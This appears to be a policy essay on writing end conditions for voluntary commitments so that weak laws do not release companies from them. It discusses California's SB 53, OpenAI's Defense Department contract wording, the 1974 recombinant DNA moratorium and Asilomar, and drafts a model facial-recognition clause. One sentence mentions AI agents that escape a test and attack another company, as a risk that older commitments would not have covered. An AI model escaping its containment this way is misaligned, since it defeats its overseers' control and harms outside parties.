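Despite the separation, SB 53 still reaches the voluntary policy in part, because it bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic wrote in a Risk Report that it was following an RSP safeguard when it knew it was not, California could sue over that statement. The state would probably have no case if Anthropic had first openly removed the safeguard from the RSP.

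## How could an end condition be written so that a weak law does not meet it?

A company can keep a weak law from ending its promise by listing the protections the law must contain, keeping the promise wherever the law lacks them, and letting an outsider judge whether it does. California's SB 53 already applies a test like this to incident reports. OpenAI said in 2026 that its contract with the US Defense Department held the department to the law as it stood at signing, but the contract wording OpenAI published does not. Biologists who paused some genetic experiments in 1974 set a reasonable condition for resuming them, but judged for themselves when to resume.

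### List what the law must contain

A company can list the protections a law must include instead of using a vague phrase like "grounded in human rights". If it promised to wait for a law that requires warrants and lets injured people sue, a law that only made police post a notice would clearly not end the commitment.

The disadvantage is that lists go out of date. If AI developers had written one in July 2023, it would probably have covered red-teaming and labeling, but not agents that escape from a test and attack another company. One remedy is to require that the law let an agency raise the law's standards over time. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks for this in any federal AI law. Under SB 53, a state department only recommends each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers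 covered, and the legislature must make any change.

A list of requirements should also include the existing protections that the law must leave in place. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so it could have satisfied even a demanding list while removing protections that the list did not mention.

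### Keep the promise wherever the law is weaker

A company can also write a separate end condition for each promise. The 2023 White House commitments last until regulations cover "substantially the same issues". They could instead have read: "Each commitment ends when a binding US rule at least as strict takes effect on the same subject." A strict enough law on labeling AI images would then end the promise on labeling, but not the promise to protect model weights.

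This stops a company from dropping eight promises when a law covers only three of them. But the company has to keep track of two sets of rules, and it has less reason to help pass a modest law that would release it from very little. The method also suits an interim code better than a sales moratorium, because a moratorium is harder to lift in parts, although a company could resume sales for some uses and not others.

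#### California's test for federal rules

SB 53 includes such a comparison in case the federal government begins collecting reports of serious AI incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer may follow federal reporting rules instead of California's only if the state's Office of Emergency Services has designated them. The office may designate them only if their reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and they are meant to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.

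Weaker federal reporting rules therefore fail SB 53's test. Senator Warner's bill of September 2026 gave developers 30 days to report most security incidents, compared with 15 in California, so its reporting rules would probably have failed, even though the bill was much stricter than SB 53 in other ways.

The office must withdraw a designation if the federal rules later become too weak. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rules and then breaks them also violates California law. This matters because the office can designate a federal guidance document, which might otherwise bind nobody.

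But the test covers only incident reports, and under another section, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Congress could therefore replace California's rules with weaker ones without having to meet any test of equivalence. A company's promise can survive preemption better than a state law can, because preemption would stop California from enforcing its rules but would not normally stop a developer from continuing to follow them voluntarily.

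### Fix the date of the standard

An end condition that compares a new law with a standard works only if the standard is fixed. If a company's commitment ends when a law at least as strict as its own policy passes, the company can weaken the policy first. A promise to respect "applicable law" has a similar problem, because what it requires changes whenever the law does.

OpenAI faced the second problem in February 2026, when it agreed to supply AI for classified work to the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". If those laws or policies were loosened, the department would still have to meet the earlier standards.

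The published wording does not support this. It lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It cites a military directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but only in a sentence about testing.

Katrina Mulligan, an OpenAI executive, said the company had "intended" "applicable law" to mean the law at signing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that a court would instead apply the law in force when the department used the system. They point out that lawyers who want to fix the law at a certain date write an explicit "freezing clause", which they would not need if ordinary wording had that effect. OpenAI published only what it called the relevant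 language, so the contract could contain such a clause elsewhere, but the company would have had every reason to publish it.

Howard and Versweyveld also doubt that a freezing clause would bind the government, because the government cannot sign away its power to make laws. But OpenAI could have spelled out the limit in the contract without freezing the law, with a term such as "a person must approve every strike". Even if Congress then changed the law, the department would still have agreed to that limit. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), which Howard and Versweyveld cite, the Supreme Court let the government change its banking rules but held it liable for breaking its contracts.

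On March 2, OpenAI added wording of this kind about surveillance. The contract now bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the department accepts that this rules out tracking people with data bought from companies. This is firmer than just referring to the law, though the new wording still begins with "Consistent with applicable laws". The published update has no similar change on weapons, so the department may be able to loosen that limit partly by rewriting its own policy.

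Tying a promise to the law as it stands on a fixed date protects the promise if the law is later weakened, but it also preserves any gaps in the law on that date. The Astral Codex Ten post *All Lawful Use* reports that current laws on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes. A better clause would refer to the law in force at signing "or any stricter law that replaces it".

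### Name a judge and a review date

The condition could have an outsider decide whether a law is strong enough to end the commitment. The company then could not talk itself into accepting a weak law, and it would have a reason to prefer a strong one. But it is hard to find someone who understands the subject, has no stake in the decision and can resist the company's persuasion.

A review date guards against waiting forever for a law that never passes. Amazon's one-year moratorium would have expired on its date, which would have let the company out of its promise. A safer clause would require the company to publish a decision on the review date and to keep its promise until it has published one.

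#### The biologists' pause of 1974

An earlier moratorium shows how much depends on who judges whether the end condition has been met. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

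The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop such molecules from spreading. This condition did not mention a law. The letter's last sentence set a looser condition, allowing work to resume once "attempts have been made" to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution" of the open questions. A scientist in a hurry could have used this wording to justify resuming early, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

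The letter also proposed an international meeting early in 1975, which served as a review date. The letter asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of this research, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines.

About 150 scientists met that February at Asilomar, a conference center in California. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Paul Berg, who had led the group behind the letter, chose the final guest list. Science for the People, an activist group, asked the participants to continue the moratorium until the public had more of a say, but they did not formally discuss this. On the last morning, an overwhelming majority agreed that "work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over". Four or five people voted against the full statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter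 but now wanted to resume without such detailed restrictions.

The new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day. Full guidelines followed in June 1976 and matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and protective clothing. Some experiments required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

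The scientists therefore had much influence over the rules that bound them. Some also had money at stake. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how Stanford's licensing office became interested in the commercial uses of recombinant DNA. Two signers of the letter, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, became the technique's legal inventors. The NIH had a stake too, because it would be regulating research that it paid for. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought this conflict of interest was irreconcilable (National Library of Medicine, *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*). A Senate report made a similar argument for a separate national commission, which university representatives called unnecessary bureaucracy (Fields, *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*).

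Yet the rules were strict. They pushed some researchers into scarce high-security laboratories, and nobody substantially relaxed them until the end of 1978. People can write strict rules for themselves, especially when they fear the same thing as everyone else.

#### The lobbying that followed

According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), Norton Zinder, another signer, was among the biologists who lobbied hard against a restrictive New York bill, which the governor vetoed in 1977. Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that some of those who had first raised the alarm were trying to block the strictest parts of Senator Edward Kennedy's federal bill. New findings had convinced them that the work could be safe.

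Harvard hired a lobbyist and drafted a bill that would have overridden local rules, and both sides agreed that the bill introduced in the House closely resembled Harvard's draft (Chira, *Playing to Win*). Harvard had reason to want this because its home city, Cambridge, had made it halt some experiments and then passed an ordinance slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines (Time, *Doomsday*).

Members of Congress introduced twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, and none became law. *Pathogen Security* concludes that scientists "avoided restrictive legislation" by acting early. That may be partly right, but Congress was also deeply divided, and Xconomy reports that Kennedy's bill died partly because two House chairmen disliked each other. The scientists tried to weaken or stop the bills, but it's uncertain how much this mattered. They were not trying to escape the moratorium, which had ended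 two years earlier.

The research caused no new epidemic, so they were probably right that the danger was smaller than they had feared. Fredrickson argues that people should not judge the Asilomar meeting by this, because nobody there could have known it.

### Add terms about lobbying

A company can promise to publish everything it sends to lawmakers about the law it is waiting for. Publication would have started the argument over Anthropic's leaked draft bill sooner. But it would also show rivals the company's strategy and push some lobbying into undocumented conversations.

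A stronger term is a promise not to lobby for a law weaker than the company's own policy. This would stop a company from using a law to lower its own standards, but the promise has to cover enforcement as well as safeguards. A promise that covered only safeguards would not have prevented Anthropic's 2024 request that California drop most penalties that could apply before harm occurred, because the company's own policy contained no such penalties.

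Such a pledge gives a company an incentive to keep its policy modest, which is another reason to fix the date of the standard. It could also stop people who have honestly changed their minds from saying so. Under it, Zinder could not have opposed the New York bill if it was stricter than the rules he had accepted, even if new evidence showed it was unnecessary. The pledge should therefore let a company ask for weaker rules if an outside judge agrees that the evidence has changed.

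### Microsoft's promise, rewritten

Here is an invented replacement for Microsoft's 2020 promise, which was to last "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights".

> We will not sell facial recognition to US police departments. This promise ends only when federal law, for each use of the technology, requires a warrant (except in emergencies), independent accuracy tests and approval by an elected body, and lets injured people sue. The American Arbitration Association will appoint three retired judges to decide whether a law qualifies. If no law has qualified by June 11, 2022, we will publish a review then and every two years after that, and may change this promise only with the judges' consent. We will publish everything we send lawmakers about facial recognition, and will not ask for a weaker law, directly or through others.

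The four protections replace "grounded in human rights". Washington State's 2020 law falls short on three of them, and on each it is weaker than the version the state's House had passed. A federal law that copied it word for word would therefore fail this test. Because the protections are written out, a later change in the law or in Microsoft's principles would not alter them.

The wording "for each use of it" keeps the promise in force for any use where the law is weaker. If Congress protected people against live tracking but not against searches of old photographs, Microsoft could sell the technology for live tracking only. It would have to disable the photograph search or forbid it by contract, which is hard to police.

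The American Arbitration Association supplies people to settle private disputes. It would have to agree to take part, and Microsoft would probably have to pay the judges, ideally a fixed sum in advance. The judges would compare a statute with a list, which is ordinary legal work.

The review date falls two years after the original promise. It makes Microsoft explain itself in public and lets the judges correct the list if it has gone out of date, but unlike Amazon's date, it does not release the company. The last sentence covers lobbying, and it includes "through others" because companies often leave unpopular requests to trade associations.

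The clause still leaves out federal agencies, as Microsoft's promise did. Congress also cannot generally order a city council to hold a vote, so to meet the clause it would probably have to forbid vendors from selling without one, or attach the requirement to police grants. And Microsoft could still withdraw the clause and accept the criticism, unless it also put the promise in a contract with somebody who could sue.

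### Objections

Congress might never pass all four protections, and a company that expects to wait forever has more reason to abandon its promise. But Congress hasn't met the vague condition either, so the stricter wording would not have delayed Microsoft's sales any further so far. It would delay them only if Congress passed a weak law, which is the situation the wording is meant to address.

A law that permits police to buy facial recognition does not oblige Microsoft to sell it, and the police can buy from another company. Microsoft can therefore keep refusing to sell after a weak law passes without overriding the legislature. Some people would still object that a company should not judge a legislature's work. Microsoft itself argued in 2018 that elected governments should regulate companies, and neither its directors nor a panel of three retired judges is elected. The objection is stronger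 when the customer is the military and few companies can supply what it needs. Even then, a supplier can say in advance which uses it will not support, so that the government knows what it is buying.

The most practical objection is that fewer companies would sign. Seven AI developers accepted the White House's loose wording in July 2023, and some would probably have refused an outside judge or limits on their lobbying. Companies that refused would be free to take customers from those that signed. However, if Malhotra and colleagues are right about the effect of a whole industry joining, a demanding code with three signatories might do less to forestall a law than an easy one with sixteen.

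A government that negotiates a code can reduce the problem by asking every company for the same terms, starting with those that burden companies least. Replacing "covering substantially the same issues" with "at least as strict" would have placed no extra burden on the 2023 signatories unless a weaker law passed, and a company that objected would have had to explain why.
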